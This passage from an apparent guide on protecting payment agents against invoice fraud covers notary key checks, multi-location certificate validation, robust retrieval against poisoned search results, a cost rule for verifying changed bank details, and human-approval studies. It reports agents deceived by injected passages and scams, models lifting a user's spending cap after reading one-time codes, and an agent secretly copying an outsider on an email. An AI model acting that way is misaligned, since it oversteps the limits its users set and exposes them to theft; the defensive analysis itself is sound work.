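One way to get separate errors is to ask from places that a single attacker can't all reach. In 2008, Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, in *Perspectives*, applied this to SSH and to websites whose certificates no authority had signed. Their system uses servers called *notaries*, spread across the internet, that regularly connect to other servers and record which keys they see. When a client meets an unfamiliar key, it does the following:

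1. It asks several notaries, chosen at random, which keys they have seen for that server and when.
2. It checks each notary's signature on the reply, so an attacker on the client's own connection can't alter the answer.
3. It accepts the key only if enough notaries have seen it for long enough. One suggested rule was three-quarters of the notaries for at least a day.

An attacker who controls a café's wifi can show the client a false key, but the notaries don't connect through the café and will report the real one. An attacker next to the server is harder to catch, because every notary's connection passes through the attacker, so even additional notaries would see the false key. The client's only protection is the notaries' record of past keys, which shows that the false key is new. This works only if the attack ends before the notaries have seen the false key for as long as the client requires.

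The same rule delays genuine changes, including urgent ones such as GitHub's replacement key.

Certificate authorities now do something similar. To check that an applicant controls a domain, an authority may look for an agreed file on the domain's website. An attacker can sometimes pass this check by feeding false routing information to nearby networks, which sends the authority's request to the attacker's server. *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), a rule agreed between certificate authorities and browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum, requires authorities to confirm the result from several places on the internet.

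Princeton University research prompted the rule. The ballot also cites attacks involving the cryptocurrency services KLAYswap and Celer Bridge, in which false routes led to malicious certificates. According to SSL.com's *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC) Arrives*, the requirement took full effect across the industry on 15 September 2025. SwissSign, another certificate authority, lists an increase to three locations in March 2026, four in June and five in December.

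The ballot says the checks substantially reduce the threat from local routing attacks but gives no figure for how many they stop. A false route that spreads across the internet could mislead the checks at every location, and the ballot leaves those attacks to other routing defences. Someone who has broken into the website itself will also pass the checks from every location. An agent still benefits without extra work, as long as its software checks certificates.

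### Answering from each page separately

When an agent searches the web, its software usually puts all the retrieved passages into the model's context together. One false passage can then persuade the model to disregard the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, avoid this by keeping the passages apart. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that software has looked up.) For short answers, one version of their system, RobustRAG, works like this:

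1. The model reads each of ten passages on its own and either answers the question or says it doesn't know.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer, counting a word only once per answer.
3. It discards words that appear in too few answers.
4. The model answers the question again using only the remaining words.

A bad passage can add at most one to any word's count, so the researchers can work out every result that an attacker with one passage could cause. Without an attack, a small model, Mistral-7B, correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about current events. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that it would still be right whatever one of the ten passages contained. In actual attacks, the attacker's chosen answer appeared at most 15% of the time, compared with over 90% for some attacks on undefended models. The counting argument doesn't depend on the model,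 so it still applies even though the models tested are old.

The guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are bad. It may also be weak for a phone number that few pages mention. At the settings Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, a word must appear in two answers if all ten passages produce an answer, but in only one if five or fewer do. In that case, a number from a single planted page would reach the final step.

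Later systems improve the method but keep a similar assumption. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of pages that the search engine ranked higher. Injecting an instruction into the top-ranked of ten passages cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 76% to 70% with this defence, and from 77% to 49% without it. The paper's main proof assumes that attackers control at most a fifth of the passages.

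*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of passages by meaning and needs more than half of the possible groups to be clean. Ten passages make 45 pairs. Two bad passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is more than half, but three leave 21, which is not. The proof for *RAGSentinel* (2026) also assumes an honest majority. Comparing passages by meaning may also work poorly for phone numbers, since two support pages that differ only in the number mean almost the same thing.

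For an airline's phone number, one page on the airline's own domain is better evidence than a vote among ten other pages. Xiang et al. and Shen et al. argue that an attacker will struggle to take over most of the top search results, which is reasonable for a question like the name of the highest mountain. But attackers did take over most of the top results for the Emirates number, and none of these systems could have recovered the right answer from ten bad sources.

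### Who can answer for each identifier

| Identifier | Who can answer | How to reach them without using the message |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | The company that answers it | The company's website, at a domain already in the verified record; a signed contract; the back of a bank card |
| Domain | The company that uses it | A signed contract; a call to a stored number; the official register, if the company is in a regulated industry |
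| Bank account | The bank, on who holds it; the supplier, on whether it wants payment there | A name check through the firm's own bank; a call to a stored number |

Checking a domain registry is a poor substitute for asking the company. The registry's records may show who controls harbourprint.example today, but not whether the printer the firm has dealt with for two years uses that domain. To verify a bank account, the firm needs answers from both the bank and the supplier.

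The agent also has to consider whether one attacker could control several of its sources. Harbour Print's email, website and customer portal may all give the same account number, but anyone who takes over the domain can control all three. A thief who has access only to the mailbox may be able to get into the portal by requesting a password reset. Matching answers from these three sources are therefore little better evidence than one answer. The landline in the contract and the bank's name check depend on a phone company and a bank, so a thief with access to the mailbox can't easily change either.

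An agent that avoids the phone numbers and links in a suspicious message can still be misled if it takes its search terms from that message. Suppose a fraudster writes on the invoice that Northgate Collections Ltd now collects Harbour Print's debts. An agent that searches for that name may find a convincing website that the fraudster built last week to support the claim. The agent should instead ask Harbour Print, using contact details the firm already has.

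A fraudster could ring in October to "update" the supplier's phone number, then send new bank details in December. If the firm accepted the October change without checking it, its December call to the stored number would reach the fraudster. The payment code should offer the bookkeeper only contact details that the firm verified independently, and it should flag any that changed in the past few months. If every detail on file is recent or came from the same mailbox, asking again can't confirm the new bank details, and the firm has to use the recovery route in the supplier's record.

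## How should an agent decide when a value is new or has changed?

An agent should check a new or changed value when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of checking. For a supplier's bank account, someone should nearly always make a phone call, because a call takes minutes and a false account may receive several payments before anyone notices.

### A rule for changed accounts

Suppose a firm gets a request to change a supplier's account. Five quantities matter:

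- c is the chance that the supplier really changes its account in a given year.
- a is the chance that a false request arrives in the supplier's name in a given year.
- L is what the firm loses if it accepts a false request.
- k is the cost of a check.
- d is the share of false requests that the check catches.

The chance P that a given request is false, and the average cost of each response, are then:

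```
P = a / (a + c)
cost of accepting = P × L
cost of checking  = k + P × (1 − d) × L
```

Checking is cheaper when k is less than P × d × L.

Suppose c is 3%, a is 1%, L is £1,000, k is £15 and d is 90%. One request in four is then false. Accepting a request without checking costs £250 on average. Checking costs £40 on average, made up of £15 for the check and £25 in losses from false requests it misses. With the other values unchanged, checking is cheaper whenever L is above about £67.

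The answer doesn't depend much on how good the check is. Even if the call caught only 60% of false requests, it would still be worth making for losses above £100. The answer depends far more on P, which is harder to estimate.

### How many requests are false?

Nobody seems to publish how often suppliers change their bank accounts. The nearest figures come from PaymentWorks, which sells supplier-management software. Its *The Benefit of Investing in a Clean Vendor Master* (2021) reports that 30% of suppliers change some of their data each year. The company's chief executive has since told Nacha (2026), the body that governs American bank-to-bank payments, that the figure is 50%.

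Both figures cover any detail, such as an address or a contact name, and the company benefits if the problem looks large. *Mandate Fraud Advice* (2016), from BCS, the British professional body for computing, calls a change of bank account "an unusual occurrence". The 3% above is therefore a guess, but probably a better one than 30%.

The best starting point for estimating false requests is the Home Office survey in which 7% of businesses with employees had experienced mandate fraud in a year. If each of those businesses had 40 suppliers and received one false request, a would be 7% ÷ 40, or 0.175% per supplier. Large companies probably face more. The American Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 finance staff, 59% of whom worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, and found that 74% of organisations reported business email compromise in 2025.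 However, business email compromise includes more than requests to change account details.

| Real changes (c) | False requests (a) | Chance that a request is false (P) | Smallest loss that justifies a £15 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 25% | £67 |
| 3% | 0.175% | 5.5% | £302 |
| 30% | 0.175% | 0.6% | £2,874 |

The firm could lose more than £640 by accepting the new account on the £640 invoice, because later payments would go to the same account. If the supplier complains after two missed payments, the loss is £1,280, or about £790 if the firm recovers 38%, the average for British business victims in 2025. Even the smaller loss is well above the threshold in the second row, so the firm should call.

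It is below the threshold in the third row. A firm whose suppliers changed banks that often would spend more on calls for small invoices than it saved. But invoice fraud can cost a small firm far more than £790. Foran (2026) reports one such loss, at Abtron Electric and Automation, in *This Ontario small business lost $36,000 in an email scam*.

Checking also delays honest suppliers. If each delay costs the firm £5 in interest and goodwill, the average cost of a check becomes k + (1 − P) × £5, where 1 − P is the share of requests that are genuine. In the second row, this raises the threshold from £302 to about £398. A delay can cost much more if a supplier won't release urgent goods until it is paid. In that case, the firm can pay the old account if it is still open, or make the call straight away.

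### What attackers do about a threshold

The rule treats a as fixed, but attackers choose how many false requests to send and how large to make them. If a firm accepts every change on invoices below £67, a fraudster can send one for £60, get the false account on record, and wait for the supplier's next large invoice. The firm should base L on everything it might pay to the account, and should not skip the check because the first payment is small.

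A fraudster can also split a large payment into several small ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) lists this among twelve attacks on approval systems. The paper's system requires a new approval once an agent's actions pass a running total, by default $200 or five actions in ten minutes. A firm also needs a longer window, because a fraudster can spread the payments over more than ten minutes.

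There are weak signs that criminals are moving to smaller payments. According to UK Finance, invoice and mandate fraud cases against businesses fell by 7% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of payments in them rose by 11%. The average payment fell from about £17,200 to £13,400. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) also found more frequent but smaller frauds in early 2026, with an average loss of £676, though few of those will have involved invoices. Neither change shows that criminals are choosing amounts to stay below a threshold.

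Ordinary code should apply the rule, because models interpret the same permission differently. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested web agents on simulated frauds. Of the deceived agents, 354 had noticed something suspicious but went ahead anyway, and 317 of those cited the user's request as their reason. A few treated a spending limit as approval to pay an unexpected fee or a private individual. In 105 tasks, agents built on different models reported the same main concern but made opposite decisions. The firm's £1,000 limit should restrict how much the agent can pay and never count as permission to pay someone new.

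### How careful firms check a change

Official advice on changed bank details is similar in Britain and Western Australia. Avon and Somerset Police's *Payment diversion fraud* tells businesses to verify the details in person or by calling a known phone number. The Small Business Development Corporation's *Beware business email compromise scams* describes almost exactly the invoice case, a regular supplier with different account details, and recommends calling the supplier using its official contact details.

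In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations said they verify transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records. This measure had the highest share of "very effective" ratings, at 63%, of the eight AFP asked about. The ratings are opinions, and no controlled test seems to have measured how many false requests a call catches. AFP also reports that 20 of every 100 fraud attempts succeed, but that figure covers all kinds of payment fraud and doesn't isolate the effect of a call. The 90% in the example is an assumption.

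A call does not verify new bank details if the phone number came from the same message. In one case that AFP describes, a fraudster posing as a client emailed new bank details, and staff confirmed them by calling the number in that email. The firm avoided a loss by luck. Its system failed to save the new account, so the first payment went to the correct one. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the firm sent a wire, which was returned because the fraudster's account couldn't accept wires. The firm spoke to the real client only after that.

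Many firms add a second approver. The Isle of Man government's cyber security centre recommends that a senior member of the finance team formally authorise any change of bank details. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises limiting the number of people who can make large payments, according to Communicate magazine's *Cyber attacks rise, NCSC issues new guidance* (2024). A second approver helps only if they check the evidence, because two people who trust the same email are no safer than one.

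A waiting period gives the real supplier time to object, as long as the firm has told the supplier about the change using the old contact details. The new account must stay inactive until the period ends. Another respondent to AFP's survey described a fraudster who took over a key supplier's mailbox and requested an account change. Staff entered the change into the system before the treasury department could confirm it.

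A small test payment can catch a mistyped number, but £1 will go through to a fraudster's account just as £640 would. The test helps against fraud only if someone then calls the supplier on a stored number and asks how much arrived. NatWest, a British bank, advises confirming receipt with the intended payee after every payment, which would at least catch a false account before the next payment. With cryptocurrency, a test payment can even help the attacker, as it apparently did in the $70 million theft.

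### When to add another step

The firm can apply the rule again after each check. In the second row of the table above, 5.5% of requests are false. If the call catches 90% of these and passes every genuine change, about 0.6% of the requests that pass are false.

For a potential loss of £790, the remaining risk is an expected loss of less than £5, so a further check should take no more than a few minutes. The average British business case in 2025 cost about £14,300 after recoveries. At that size, the expected loss is about £83, which easily justifies calling a second contact or waiting several days.

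This works only if the second check can catch what the first one missed. Two common ways for a fraudster to defeat the call affect the other steps very differently:

| Step | The fraudster can clone a voice | The fraudster changed the stored phone number first |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the stored number | Still works, because the fraudster would also have to answer the supplier's line | Fails |
| Second approver | Works if approval requires a login; fails if a familiar voice on the phone is enough | Works only if the approver checks when the number changed, or uses another contact |
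| Waiting period | Still works | Works only if the firm also notifies an older contact |
| Test payment | Adds nothing unless the firm calls the supplier | Fails, because the fraudster can confirm the amount |

Cloned voices are therefore mainly a danger on incoming calls. In AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated*, 6% of respondents reported a confirmed deepfake incident, but 40% weren't sure whether they had experienced one. After a faked payment request on Slack, one organisation began requiring new suppliers to confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. The recording may be useful as evidence, but the call is a weak check because staff don't know what a new supplier should look like, and fraudsters can fake video too.

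A changed phone number is more serious, because the firm uses that number to verify everything else. NatWest tells customers to treat any request to change a supplier's regular contact information as suspicious, and RBS's *Why are call-backs so important in fighting fraud?* recommends a call-back for these changes too. In the formula, L for a false phone number includes every false bank account that the firm could later confirm by calling it. A changed phone number can therefore need a stricter check than a £640 invoice, even though the change moves no money.

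### How often do people catch a bad request?

An agent's developer might want to replace the phone call with an "approve" button. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use such a button by asking 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

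| What the prompt contained | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

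Bad approvals clearly fell as people got more information. Rearranging the information may also have helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Of the bad requests that were visibly wrong, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, people approved 10 of 40 with the full log and 7 of 40 with the rearranged version.

People would probably do worse at work than in the study. Half the requests in the study were bad, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, whereas a bookkeeper might see one bad request in several years.

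If these results carry over to bank details, we can put them into the rule. With P at 25% and L at £1,000, approval from a short description leaves an expected loss of about £138, and the best prompt leaves about £60. The phone call costs £40, including the caller's time. Clicking a button is nearly free, but it doesn't catch enough to replace the call.

Other studies also found that people are poor at detecting problems. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong when the only warning was a notice at the start, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so these percentages may not be exact. None of the nine tasks involved paying a wrong recipient, and a skewed medical report is probably harder to notice than a changed account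 number. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent and were often highly confident even when they missed errors that caused no visible failure.

People who see too many prompts stop reading them or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in another 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do.

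The firm can avoid most of this by asking only about changes. With 40 suppliers invoicing monthly, approving every payment means 480 prompts a year, while approving only account changes means one or two, based on the estimates in the second row of the first table. That is few enough for the bookkeeper to make a proper call each time, unlike the users in Gutmann's organisations, who apparently never asked about a changed key.

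### What the prompt should contain

The approver needs to see the old value, the new value and the source of the new value, all taken from the software's own records and not from the agent's description. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of bad actions when given the agent's own description, and 98% when given a prompt that software built from the actual tool call.

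In one example, an agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 models approved the email based on the agent's description, but refused it when they could see both recipients. The fuller prompt also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Kodathala and colleagues had no human participants, so the 98% doesn't estimate what a bookkeeper would catch.

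European rules tie a customer's approval of a remote payment to the amount and payee the customer sees, so changing either cancels the approval. An agent's approvals should work the same way.

For the invoice, the software could add two lines to the prompt suggested earlier, one with the number to call and one for the supplier's answer:

```
CHANGE OF BANK ACCOUNT: supplier 114, Harbour Print Ltd
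Old account:    00-11-22, 12345678 (confirmed 27 November 2026)
New account:    00-33-44, 87654321
Source:         text of an email received 1 December 2026
Number to call: 01632 960114 (from the signed contract, never changed)
Account the supplier read out on the call: [            ]
```

The bookkeeper can see that the accounts differ, but only the supplier knows whether it has changed banks. The last line therefore requires the bookkeeper to type in the account number the supplier reads out, so they can't approve the change with a quick click. The bookkeeper shouldn't read the new number to the supplier first, because a distracted person may just say yes. Nobody seems to have tested this design, and a careless bookkeeper could still copy the number from the line above.

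The agent must not be able to answer the confirmation prompt itself. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine out of ten models lifted a user's spending cap when they could read the one-time codes sent to the user's email. An agent with access to the firm's mailbox therefore shouldn't be able to approve a change with a code sent there. Telling the agent to ask first isn't enough either, because many attacks in CrAIBench still succeeded with that instruction in place.

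### Default actions

The table applies the rule to four kinds of identifier. "Long disuse" means the value has passed its recheck date or the firm hasn't dealt with the party for about a year. BCS also advises questioning payment details after a gap between orders, using contact details from another source.

| Identifier | First use | Match | Mismatch | Long disuse | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
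| Bank account | Hold; call a number that didn't come from the invoice, and run the bank's name check | Pay the stored account | Hold; call the stored number | Hold; confirm the account by phone | The firm may not recover a payment to a fraudster |
| Phone number | Take it from a signed contract or the company's known website | Call it | Keep the old number; call it to ask about the new one | Don't use it to approve changes until another contact confirms it | Phone companies reissue numbers, and this one verifies other details |
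| Domain | Take it from a contract, an official register or a call to a verified number | Open it | Don't open it or enter a password; ask the company by phone | Ask by phone whether the company still uses it | Anyone can buy a lapsed domain or register a similar one |
| Wallet address | Get it from the recipient and confirm every character over a second channel | Pay the stored address | Refuse; never copy an address from the payment history | Ask whether the recipient still controls it | Generally, no bank can recall the payment |

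These defaults suit a firm with a stable list of suppliers. A household agent that meets a new seller every day can't call each one. It can instead use a card or another payment method that offers refunds and lets the payment company supply the merchant's account details. It can also cap its total spending with new sellers at a low amount and refuse to send them direct bank transfers.

An agent has reason to act without asking when a value matches the one on record, but software should still look for suspicious patterns in how the record changes over time. SAP, a business software company, offers a check that finds supplier bank details that someone changed and later changed back, and flags any payments made in between. After such a fraud, the record shows the supplier's real account again, so an agent that compares only the current value would miss it.

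### The invoice, from arrival to payment

1. On 1 December the £640 invoice arrives with the new account. The payment code holds the payment and sends the bookkeeper the prompt above.
2. A £15 call is worth making, because it prevents an expected loss of about £39 (5.5% × 90% × £790).
3. The bookkeeper sees that the stored phone number hasn't changed, calls it, and asks which account the firm should pay.

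If the supplier reads out the old account number, the invoice was false. The bookkeeper rejects the change and warns the supplier, and the firm pays the old account. The firm accepts no other changes sent from the supplier's email account, including a new phone number, until the supplier has secured that account.

If the supplier reads out the new account number, the bookkeeper types it in, and the code compares it with the one on the invoice. The bank checks the account against the name on record and reports a match. The owner approves the change, and the code notifies the supplier's second contact. The firm waits three days, which does little harm if the invoice isn't due yet, and then pays the new account. When the supplier says the money has arrived, the code records that date as the account's latest confirmation.

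If nobody answers, the bookkeeper tries the accounts manager's mobile number and then visits the supplier. The payment stays on hold no matter how many reminders arrive by email.

The agent shouldn't pay the new account based on the invoice alone. But by the estimates used here, about 19 in 20 such requests are genuine, and the firm will usually pay the new account a few days later.
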